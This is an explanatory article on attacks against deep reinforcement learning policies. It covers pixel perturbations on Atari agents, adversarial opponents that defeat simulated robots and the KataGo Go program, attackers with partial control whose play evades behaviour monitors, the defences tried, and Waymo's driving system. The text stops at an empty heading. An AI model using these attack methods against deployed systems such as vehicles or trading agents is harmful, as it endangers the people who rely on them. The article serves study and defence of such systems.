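# Deep reinforcement learning in driving, negotiation and trading, and how other participants can attack it

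## Deep reinforcement learning and the limits on what an attacker can change

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network to choose actions by rewarding good outcomes over many trials. Designers write a scoring rule instead of specifying what the software should do in each situation, then adjust the network so that actions that scored well become more likely. The method is best known from games. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, relied on it. Researchers have also tried it on driving, negotiation and automated trading.

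A self-driving car shares the road with other drivers, and trading software shares an exchange with other traders. Some of these people may want the software to fail. They can rarely break into the computer, but they can change the software's input by driving a car, placing an order, sending a message or publishing a headline. What they can achieve depends on what data the software acts on and how much of it they can influence.

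### Agents, observations, rewards and policies

The agent is the software that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it deals with. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is the data available to it at that moment, and responds with an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep RL the policy is a neural network, so changing the policy means changing the network's weights, the numbers inside it. A policy's feed is the stream of observations that reaches it while it is in use.

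An agent's observations usually leave out part of the environment's state, such as a cyclist behind a parked van or the lowest price a seller would accept. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard formal model for this, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent never sees the true state directly.

For driving, for example, *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) defines the observation, action and reward. CARLA is a free simulator of city streets with traffic, pedestrians and weather. The observation is a set of sensor readings, such as camera images and speed. The action is three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake. The reward is the sum of five terms. Speed and progress towards the destination raise it, while collision damage, driving on the sidewalk and straying into the opposite lane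 lower it.

Training starts from a network with random weights, which drives badly. The simulator runs an episode, which ends when the car arrives, hits something or runs out of time. The training algorithm then shifts the weights so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more probable, and another episode begins. What the algorithm tries to raise is the return, a sum of all the rewards still to come in which later ones count for less:

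G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, so a policy can learn to brake now to avoid a collision later. Some algorithms adjust the policy directly. Others, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), train the network to estimate the return from each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

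Deep reinforcement learning takes many trials. Dosovitskiy's team trained their agent for 10 million steps, about 12 days of non-stop driving, and considered that little by the standards of the field. The result also depends heavily on what the reward penalises. In three of four test conditions, their RL driver went further between collisions with pedestrians than the two other driving systems they tried, and they think the large penalty for such collisions may explain this. It still hit a static object about every 420 metres in the town where it had trained.

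Learning normally stops before deployment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Policies* that for safety-critical systems it is standard practice to validate a model and then freeze it, because further training could introduce untested faults. A company can retrain the model and release a new version, but the weights don't change between versions. A policy that makes a mistake is therefore just as likely to repeat it in the same situation, and an attacker who can watch the policy's actions can practise against it while it stays the same.

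### Direct attacks: editing the observation

Most early research on attacking deep RL let the attacker edit the observation before it reached the network, which outsiders can seldom do. In this kind of attack, called a direct attack, the victim (the system under attack) receives o + d and acts on that, where o is the true observation and d is the attacker's change. A limit keeps d small, typically by requiring that no single entry of o change by more than some amount ε.

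Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to try it on RL agents that had finished training. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and policies from three training algorithms. Each policy saw the last four frames of the game as 84-by-84 greyscale images, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. To find d they borrowed the fast gradient sign method from research on image classifiers. It works out, for every pixel, whether a slightly brighter value would push the policy towards or away from the action it currently prefers, and then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

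d = ε · sign(∇ₒJ)

Here J is a loss that grows as the policy departs from its preferred action, and ∇ₒJ is the slope of that loss with respect to each pixel. Changing one pixel has a tiny effect on the loss, but changing all 28,224 in the directions that increase it can make the policy choose a different action.

With ε = 0.001, scores in many cases fell by half or more. Storing the altered frame as an ordinary 8-bit image would make it identical to the original, because neighbouring brightness levels are about 0.004 apart. The result shows how fragile the network is, but nobody could carry out this attack by holding something up in front of an ordinary camera. The attacker has to alter the network's input directly, after the camera and the preprocessing code have produced it.

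One variant concentrated the same total change in a few pixels, altering each by a large amount, and did the most damage. In Pong, the most effective such change amounted to a fake ball below the real one. Huang and colleagues also tested attackers without access to the victim's weights. Such an attacker can train their own policy on the same game, compute d for that policy, and use d on the victim. These attacks were weaker, especially when the two policies came from different training algorithms, but they still cut scores significantly in most games.

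Later work improved the attack without changing the access it needs. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that pushing a policy off its preferred action at every step is a poor way to minimize its reward, since the sequence of actions that leads to the worst outcome may begin with sensible ones. Their attacker first trains a deceptive policy that seeks the lowest possible reward, then picks each perturbation d so that the victim imitates that policy. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) instead limits the attacker's knowledge to recordings of the task done safely, with no weights and no trial queries. This attacker still reads and alters the robot's observation at every control step. Anyone with that much access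 to a robot could presumably send commands to the motors instead.

The effect of direct attacks also varies by task. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) ran 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence on two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway, with ε up to 0.05. They measured how much of its normal score each agent kept, averaged over the range of ε. Without a defence, the worst-hit lander kept 59%, while every highway driver kept at least about 97%. The highway result calls for some caution, because one of the three drivers kept exactly 100% under every attack and defence, which looks more like a policy that hardly uses its observations than a robust one.

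The defences sometimes did more harm than the attacks. Two filters meant to catch abnormal observations cut one highway driver, which no attack had hurt, to between 15% and 32% of its normal score. Temporal smoothing, which averages the last three observations, lifted the worst-hit lander from 59% to 75% of its normal score but cut the highway driver's score by nearly half, although Mohan and colleagues single it out as consistently strong.

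### Indirect attacks: acting where the victim can see

Adam Gleave, then at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that an attacker breaking a system by adding a little noise "doesn't seem realistic" (*Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack*). In 2019, he and his co-authors proposed an alternative in which the attacker acts within the environment but has no access to the data.

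Suppose an attacker and a victim share an environment in state s, where the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action v. The next state depends on s, a and v, and the victim observes the part of that state that its sensors pick up. In an indirect attack, the attacker can influence what the victim observes only through a, so it can show the victim only observations that one of its available actions would produce.

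This limit differs in kind from a small ε and is not simply tighter. A truck pulling across a lane changes a large part of the camera image by far more than the Atari attackers allowed themselves, but it cannot darken every pixel of the sky by 0.001.

In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a driver can change what another car's camera records by moving a car, but cannot make a building disappear. Parking a truck in front of the building would hide it, but the camera would then record the truck. Their trader can place and cancel orders on an exchange, and the victim's market data will show both actions. The trader cannot edit a third party's orders, though the third party may react to what the trader does. In negotiation, the attacker can write only its own messages. In the bargaining game from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), each side privately sees what the items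 are worth to it, and the other side can neither read nor change those values.

The two kinds of attack differ in the route by which the change gets in. Huang's team suggested that paint on a road surface might confuse a car's lane-following policy. That would be an indirect attack, however odd the pattern, because a person with a brush could produce it. The route can also differ between sensors. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) looks at mobile robots that combine a camera with LiDAR (a laser rangefinder), and starts from the premise that an attacker cannot control all of these inputs equally. In the attack it studies, the attacker plants visual triggers in a small part of the training data, but even there leaves the LiDAR readings unchanged.

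### Four questions for each case

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard vocabulary for such attacks, sorts them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. It has no heading for cost, but cost matters a good deal once the attacker has to act in public. The nine cases that follow therefore each consider the attacker's goals, capabilities, knowledge and costs.

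- How much of the feed can the attacker write? A counterparty in a two-sided negotiation writes half the conversation. One trader among thousands writes a sliver of the market data, and one driver fills a part of the camera image that depends on where the car is.
- What must the attacker know? With white-box access the attacker has the victim's weights, as in the main Atari experiments. With black-box access the attacker sees only the victim's actions. Gray-box access lies between them and adds some partial information about the victim.
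- What does the attack cost? Finding it may take computing time and many practice runs against the victim or a copy. Carrying it out has its own price: another trader may fill an order before the attacker can cancel it, and a driver who provokes a crash may be in it.
- What does the attacker gain? In a zero-sum setting one side's gain is the other's loss, so whatever hurts the victim pays the attacker. In a general-sum setting both can gain or both can lose.

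Failures in driving are harder to interpret because driving is a general-sum game. Gleave and colleagues used only zero-sum games in their experiments on simulated robots because, in a collaborative game like driving, even the optimal policy may be exploitable. Any driver willing to risk a collision can take advantage of a car that gives way to avoid one, and better training could fix this only by making the car more dangerous.

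### What the 2019 deployment claim rested on

The 2019 paper presented the threat as practical. Its introduction stated that RL "has been applied" in autonomous driving, negotiation and automated trading, and cited one source for each. The three sources provide very different kinds of evidence.

The paper cited for driving describes the CARLA simulator, and none of its tests used a real road. The RL driver came last of the three systems tested. On the hardest task, reaching a destination through traffic and pedestrians, it succeeded in 7% of attempts under the conditions it had trained in. A modular system with a hand-written planner succeeded in 77%, and a network trained on about 14 hours of recorded driving to imitate human drivers succeeded in 83%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give several possible reasons for the RL driver's poor performance, including that RL is brittle and that a realistic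 simulator runs too slowly for the usual search over training settings.

Their comparison also shows that "AI driver" is too coarse a label. The modular system used a neural network to recognise roads and obstacles, and hand-written rules to decide what to do about them. The imitator was a neural network that turned camera images into steering commands, and its training used no rewards. Only the third system learned to drive by RL. An attack that fools one of these designs is weak evidence about whether it would fool the other two.

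The citation for negotiation is a paper by Lewis and colleagues on a Facebook research project whose agents bargained with online workers over imaginary books, hats and balls. The citation for trading is a newspaper report, Laura Noonan's "JPMorgan develops robot to execute trades" (Financial Times, July 2017). According to the summary in Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017), the bank had tested LOXM, software that used deep RL to execute client orders, in Europe and planned to extend it worldwide. The trading citation is the only one of the three that concerns a commercial product, and the account of that product comes from the bank's own executives.

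So "has been applied" was true of research and, if the bank described its software accurately, of one product. A year later, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) made the weaker claim that RL policies "may soon be widely deployed", with research under way in the same three sectors. The 2019 citations support that claim better. The nine cases test how far the stronger claim holds now.

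## Simulated robots and Go programs beaten by strange opponents

The clearest experiments on indirect attacks come from games, because a game has a definite winner, the attacker can make only the moves open to an ordinary player, and researchers can replay a match many times. Gleave and colleagues began in 2019 with simulated robots that play football and wrestle. Later teams attacked Go programs far stronger than any human player.

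### Folding the victim into the environment

The method treats the shared environment as a two-player Markov game, in which chance also plays a part in how the state s and the two players' actions, a and v, lead to the next state s′:

s′ ~ T(s, a, v)

The attacker then receives a reward R(s, a, v, s′). Such games are usually hard to solve, because each player's best policy depends on what the other does and both keep changing. A victim with frozen weights doesn't change. It samples its actions from a fixed distribution π_v(· | s), so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, much like the friction of the floor. What remains is a problem with a single agent:

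T_a(s, a) = T(s, a, v) and R_a(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, v, s′), where v ~ π_v(· | s)

The attacker looks for the policy π_a that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

Σ γᵗ R_a(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), where a_t ~ π_a(· | s_t) and s_{t+1} ~ T_a(s_t, a_t)

An attacker who knows the physics of the game still cannot write down T_a, because it depends on the victim's policy, which the attacker cannot see. But RL can learn from many trials without the formula, and the attacker gets those trials by playing the victim repeatedly. Black-box access is therefore enough if the attacker can practise without limit against the victim or a copy of it. The same reduction works for any frozen policy, including a trading agent on a simulated exchange.

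Gleave's team solved the remaining problem with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. After each batch of games, PPO adjusts the policy directly. A large change can ruin a working policy, so PPO limits the size of each change. Once an action has become 20% more probable than it was at the start of the batch, the algorithm gives no credit for raising its probability further in that update. The attacker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

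### A blocker that never stands up

Trapit Bansal and colleagues had already trained the victims and published their weights. They used self-play, which trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million time steps, at most 3% as many as its victim, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. However, the attacker had the easier task of learning to beat one opponent that never adapted.

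In a game called You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner fails. A normal blocker from Bansal's collection won 47% of games, while the attacker won 86% in the same role. The attacker dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

One test shows that the runner lost to the attacker because of what it observed. The runner's policy receives the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints. The team built a "masked" runner by replacing the opponent's joint positions with fixed values from a typical start of the game, so the runner could not see the opponent's movements. Masking made the runner worse against the normal blocker, whose wins rose from 47% to 78%, but the masked runner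 won 99% of games against the attacker. The attacker's body was still there and obeyed the same physics, so its effect must have come almost entirely through the runner's observations.

Any unfamiliar behaviour might have confused the runner, so the experimenters also tried an opponent that moved at random and one that did nothing. Each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass, so the attacker's success there depended on the particular strange posture it had learned in training. The result was less clear in Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out, where random and motionless goalkeepers stopped the kicker in 30% to 50% of games. The trained attacker did better, but some of its success in that game took no skill.

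Recordings of the runner's network also support this. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the network's internal activity during games against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how probable the activity in other games was. Games against the attacker produced the least probable activity, slightly less probable than games against the random opponent.

The attack was weaker in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses, so the attacker could not win by lying down. Instead it learned to kneel in a stable position at the centre of the ring. One of the three humanoid victims fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle the attacker. Against the other two, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents managed. These results also depend on a rule change. In Bansal's version, a wrestler who fell before any contact got a draw, but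 Gleave's team counted this as a loss so that attacks without contact could succeed.

With four-legged "ant" robots in place of humanoids, the attacker did much worse still. The victim observes 15 numbers describing an ant opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid's, so the team took this result as support for their hypothesis that a victim is easier to fool when the attacker controls more of its input. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

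### Retraining the victim, and what the result says about self-play

The obvious defence is to train the victim further against the attacker. Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, and the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to beat normal blockers. A second runner, trained against both the attacker and a normal blocker, kept most of its ordinary skill, though the normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 48% to 57%.

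Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack against the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first ones had. They also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner. The team found this somewhat encouraging because retraining seemed to have stopped attackers from winning by confusion alone and forced them to make physical contact. They suggested training against a growing pool of varied opponents.

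These results show that self-play can run for hundreds of millions of steps without reaching a Nash equilibrium. Two policies in a zero-sum game form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. If the original runner and its normal opponent had reached one, no replacement blocker could have won more often against that runner than the normal blocker did, but the attacker won nearly twice as often.

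The experiment is weaker evidence about self-play in general. All the victims came from one project, idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, and other training schemes might get closer to one in practice. The attack also gives only a lower bound on a victim's exploitability, meaning how much it loses against its worst possible opponent. The two sumo victims that held up may still be vulnerable to an opponent that the attack did not find.

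### Greater skill: the attack on KataGo

The humanoid robots were clumsy, and a more capable policy might not have had the same weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

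KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. To choose a move, it combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a tree search that explores how the game might continue. Visits measure the amount of search and are roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. The team estimates that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

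The attackers could only place stones or pass, as in any game of Go. In training they had gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. The researchers chose this limit themselves, since anyone can download KataGo. An ordinary Go program uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves during tree search, but the attacker used KataGo's. Because a network with random weights loses every game to a strong opponent, the attacker trained first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones whenever it was winning often enough.

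The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo running without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, a region doesn't count as territory if it contains enemy stones, even ones with no hope of surviving. The attacker scattered stones through KataGo's territory, KataGo passed too early, and the attacker then passed and won on points. Human players would normally agree to remove those stones, so this win rests partly on a technicality. When KataGo was given a hand-written rule that stopped it from passing while the result could still change, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

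The team then trained a second attacker against KataGo with that rule in place, which found a real flaw in KataGo's play. The attacker draws KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human in KataGo's position would easily capture the small group first. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

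This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Its win rate fell slowly as KataGo searched more. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later re-estimated KataGo's computing in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and revised the figure to 10%. The attack took far more computing than eight hours on four processor cores, so KataGo's skill made the weakness harder to find but did not remove it.

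The attacker plays Go badly. *Human games*, the project's page of game records, lists two games in which Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, which would easily beat Wang. Ranking the three players by general strength would therefore not reveal KataGo's vulnerability to the attacker.

### People who learned the attack

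Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the same attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, citing a Financial Times report, gives the figure as 14 wins in 15 games. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

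When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, faced KataGo in ordinary play in 2026, the organisers gave him a two-stone head start and extra time to make the match roughly even, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Pelrine's opponent was a program several years older, but it is still striking that he gave it nine stones.

Pelrine's games also showed that a person could exploit the weakness after reading some game records, although finding it had taken years of processor time and a copy of KataGo. The method worked against other programs too, though people used it much more successfully than the trained attacker did. Without further training, the attacker beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in only 6.1% and 3.5% of games, because its search kept predicting KataGo's moves. People who understood the method beat both programs, as well as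 FineArt, whose code is not public. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop a method on an open system and then use it on a closed one.

### Three defences for Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could not win any of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After Wang's team trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the ring.

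Tseng and colleagues then tested the defence more thoroughly, along with two others. Go should favour the defender, because the programs are far better than people, the attacker has few legal moves, and in a zero-sum game playing well does not in principle conflict with playing safely. The team first attacked newer KataGo networks that had trained on more of these special positions. Next they ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the current victim and the victim then learned to beat that attacker. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why the program misjudged large rings.

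New attackers beat all three. The table gives results from Tseng and colleagues, including those they reused from the earlier work. The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the computing used to train the victim.

| Victim | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the victim's |
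|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Cyclic | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 10 million | Cyclic | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, special positions | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, special positions | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, special positions | 65,536 | Cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, special positions | 4,096 | Cyclic | 75% | 9% |
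| KataGo, May 2024, special positions | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | Cyclic, final attacker | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Cyclic, final attacker | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% | 467% |

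In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

The nine rounds show most clearly why retraining falls short. Each victim learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and still beat the earlier ones. The next attacker then varied the size of the ring or the group inside it. People hardly notice such differences, but the victim's training did not carry over. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the victims against them. The final victim was also weaker at ordinary play, losing 66%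 of games to the undefended KataGo it had started from.

The defences gave some protection. The attacker that won 81% against the nine-round victim at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping it. The transformer figure of 467% is high because that victim received only 563 GPU-days of training, while the attacker's total includes all the compute used to train the original cyclic attacker. Its extra training took about 409 GPU-days, still less than the victim's. The transformer was also weaker than KataGo, reaching the level of top human players only at about 32,768 visits.

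Whether any of these programs counts as robust depends on the measure, and Tseng and colleagues propose three. The first two are how much computing an attacker needs and how quickly extra search lets the victim recover, and the defences improved somewhat on both. The third is whether an ordinary human player, stepping in at the right moment, could reliably have avoided the loss. Every defended program failed this test, because an amateur can answer these attacks virtually every time.

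The researchers think self-play itself is the most likely remaining cause. A program that only plays an opponent as strong as itself, with the same habits, may rarely build these rings and so never learn to judge them. They did not test the alternatives they list, such as training against a varied population of opponents, or a victim that keeps learning while under attack.

The later paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* presents ResTNet, a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that one version resisted the cyclic attacker better than a purely convolutional network. Tseng's team describe the hybrid design as more robust but still vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, an attack method that searches directly for situations in which a policy plays badly, without training an attacker. A search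 that needs less compute could also help defenders, since finding attacks was the compute-intensive part of the nine rounds.

KataGo itself moved to transformers in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks play significantly better and misread complicated fights less often. The published attacks all predate these networks. The networks may well resist the old attackers, as every defended program did, but only training a new attacker against them would show whether the weakness is gone.

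### Attackers who never touch the victim

In Go and in robot wrestling, the attacker is the victim's opponent, so the victim has to respond to it. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker that the victim has no need to respond to. Their robot carries two boxes to a cart in a simple simulated world, while a simulated human walks about on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The human cannot block or push the robot and does not affect the task, but the robot's policy receives the human's position as part of its input.

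The robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for delivering it, up to a maximum of 6, and loses 0.005 points at every step. Lim and Soh trained five robots with PPO alongside a human who moved at random. For each robot, they then trained three attackers to play the human and lower the robot's score. The robots scored close to the maximum against the random walker. Against the most damaging attacker, the average score fell by 126%, to below zero, because a robot that stands still keeps losing points. The robots usually failed this way. When the attacker loitered near a corner of the map, the robot stopped on its way to a box and stayed there until time ran out.

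The experiment is evidence against the idea that these attacks depend on a large, complicated input. The robot observes only about a dozen numbers, all accurate, and two of them give the attacker's position. Those two are useless for the task, but the policy had not learned to ignore them. The random walker rarely went far, so the robot had little experience of a human standing in the corner.

Some attackers also worked against robots they had not trained against. One robot's average score fell by 6.05 points against an attacker trained on a different robot. This could make attacks easier, because the most demanding requirement of the original method is a copy of the target to train against. However, the robots had the same task, training algorithm and network design. Attacking systems from different companies would be a much harder test.

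Lim and Soh found a simple remedy. They trained new robots alongside a human who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, and so covered more of the map. These robots averaged at least 5.27 points against each of the fifteen attackers. The paper doesn't make clear whether the attackers had practised against the new robots. With KataGo, such practice made the difference between losing every game and winning most of them. It is also far easier for a designer to cover a small map with a wandering human than to cover everything other people might do in a city street.

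*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends adversarial policies to settings with several parties, where the attacker controls neutral agents instead of the victim's opponent. It also tests existing defences, including CAMP, which is meant for direct attacks and had no effect on attackers that worked through their own behaviour.

### Attackers with only partial control

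So far the attacker has chosen every move that its agent makes. Someone who hijacks a drone or a piece of software might have control only some of the time. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, model this by letting the attacker's policy act with probability p at each step, while the agent's normal policy acts the rest of the time:

π(· | s) = (1 − p) · π_normal(· | s) + p · π_attack(· | s)

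They call p the attack budget. At p = 1 this is the attack of Gleave and colleagues, and at p = 0 there is no attack. A small budget limits the harm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor, the attack can change the victim's expected return by at most

2p / (1 − γ)²

This bound guarantees very little at realistic discount factors. At γ = 0.99 no policy can earn a return above 100, and the bound passes 100 as soon as p exceeds 0.005, so it rules out a total loss only if the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose when γ is close to 1.

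A smaller budget also makes an attack harder to notice. An opponent that lies on the floor is conspicuous. In a simulated sumo game, Liu's team found that play looked much more normal with an attacker restricted to p = 0.2 than with an unrestricted attacker that won equally often. A monitor that watches for strange behaviour would therefore have less to detect.

Their defence is a form of adversarial training, which trains a system against attacks so that it learns to withstand them. It aims to minimize the victim's exploitability, defined for a victim policy π_v as

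Expl(π_v) = − min V(π_v, (1 − p) · π_normal + p · π_attack)

where V is the victim's expected return and the minimum runs over every possible π_attack. Simply training the two sides in turn can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors: the victim learns to beat rock, the attacker switches to scissors, and the victim has to start again. Liu and colleagues avoid this by having the attacker learn much faster than the victim. In the exact version, the attacker finds its best possible policy before each small step by the victim. In the practical version, both sides update together, but the attacker's steps are far larger. The victim is then always training against something close to its worst case, and has no chance to specialise against one outdated opponent.

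This procedure provably brings the victim's exploitability, averaged over training, as close as desired to the lowest achievable level. The number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions and with the accuracy required. None of the KataGo retraining had such a guarantee.

The proof makes strong assumptions, though. It treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for each action in each state, whereas deep RL uses a neural network. It also assumes that training can reach the important states reasonably often. A bound that grows polynomially with the number of states doesn't help in Go, which has around 10¹⁷² states. The lowest achievable exploitability may still be high, particularly in a general-sum setting like driving.

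Liu's team tested the method on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, and on simulated sumo. In Kuhn poker, a computer can calculate the attacker's best policy exactly, and the victims approached the least exploitable policy. In sumo, which needs neural networks, that calculation is impossible, so the team used PPO to train new attackers against each finished victim. These attackers scored lower against the new method's victim than against victims from ordinary self-play or from adversarial training at a single speed, though the comparison covers only the attackers that PPO found.

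## Reinforcement learning in self-driving cars on public roads

RL has since moved from those experiments, where robots and Go programs could lose thousands of games without hurting anyone, to cars that carry passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, states that it trains its driving software partly by RL in simulation, and its cars run with nobody behind the wheel. So the 2019 claim that RL "has been applied" in autonomous driving is now true of a commercial service. However, an attacker on the street would have to attack the whole car, and the learned policy is only one part of it.

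### One model behind a driver, a simulator and a critic

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes one large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model, and three systems derived from it: a driver that plans the car's path, a simulator that generates virtual traffic, and a critic that grades the driving.

The foundation model processes the scene with two components. The first combines data from cameras, lidar and radar into a list of objects, plus embeddings, strings of numbers that encode detail missing from the list. The second is a vision-language model, a network that relates images to text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini, and it handles rare scenes in which meaning matters more than geometry. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear. Judging by geometry alone, the car would be free to drive on, but the vision-language model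 can signal that it should take another route or turn around. A decoder uses both components' outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate possible paths for the car.

These models are too large to run in a car in real time, so Waymo uses distillation, which trains a smaller "student" network to reproduce the behaviour of a large "teacher". The simulator and the critic also have student versions, because Waymo runs them over enormous distances. An attacker would face the student driver, since that is the version that runs in the car. Distillation trains the student to match its teacher on the training data but doesn't guarantee a match in situations far from that data, so the student and teacher could have different weaknesses.

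### Where reinforcement learning enters

Waymo uses RL in what it calls the inner learning loop, where the driver trains in a simulator and the critic evaluates its driving. In the outer loop, the critic finds poor driving in records of real driverless trips, Waymo generates better alternatives, and the driver trains on those. Waymo tests the new version in simulation before releasing it. From Waymo's description, the outer loop seems closer to learning from corrected examples than to trial and error.

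The simulator has to react to the driving policy, which recorded traffic can't do. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, compares replayed data to stepping into a video. If a car drove straight through a junction in the recording but the policy brakes there in the replay, the recorded car behind keeps going and hits it. The policy is then penalized for what may have been the right decision. In a closed-loop simulation, the car behind brakes as well.

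In its description of the training loop, Waymo does not name the RL algorithm, list the reward terms or state how much of the driver's behaviour comes from RL. This missing information matters when applying the robot and Go results to these cars, because the victims in those studies had learned mainly by playing against themselves, whereas Waymo's driver also learns from human driving, its own past trips and whatever Gemini has learned.

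### The layer that checks each path

A separate onboard system checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it, and can reject the path. Thirumalai presents this validation layer as Waymo's response to "end-to-end" designs, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, he said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety bar.

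Thirumalai calls this validation layer AI-based and says it incorporates techniques like RL. The layer may also depend on the model it checks. Waymo credits the foundation model's list of objects and road features with making validation possible, and the decoder produces some of the signals for checking paths. Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't say whether the layer also reads the sensors directly.

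A check of this kind should stop an attacker from causing a senseless manoeuvre, like the simulated runner's fall, if the car has perceived the scene correctly. If the car has misread the scene, a dangerous path can still pass every check.

### Learning to drive against copies of oneself

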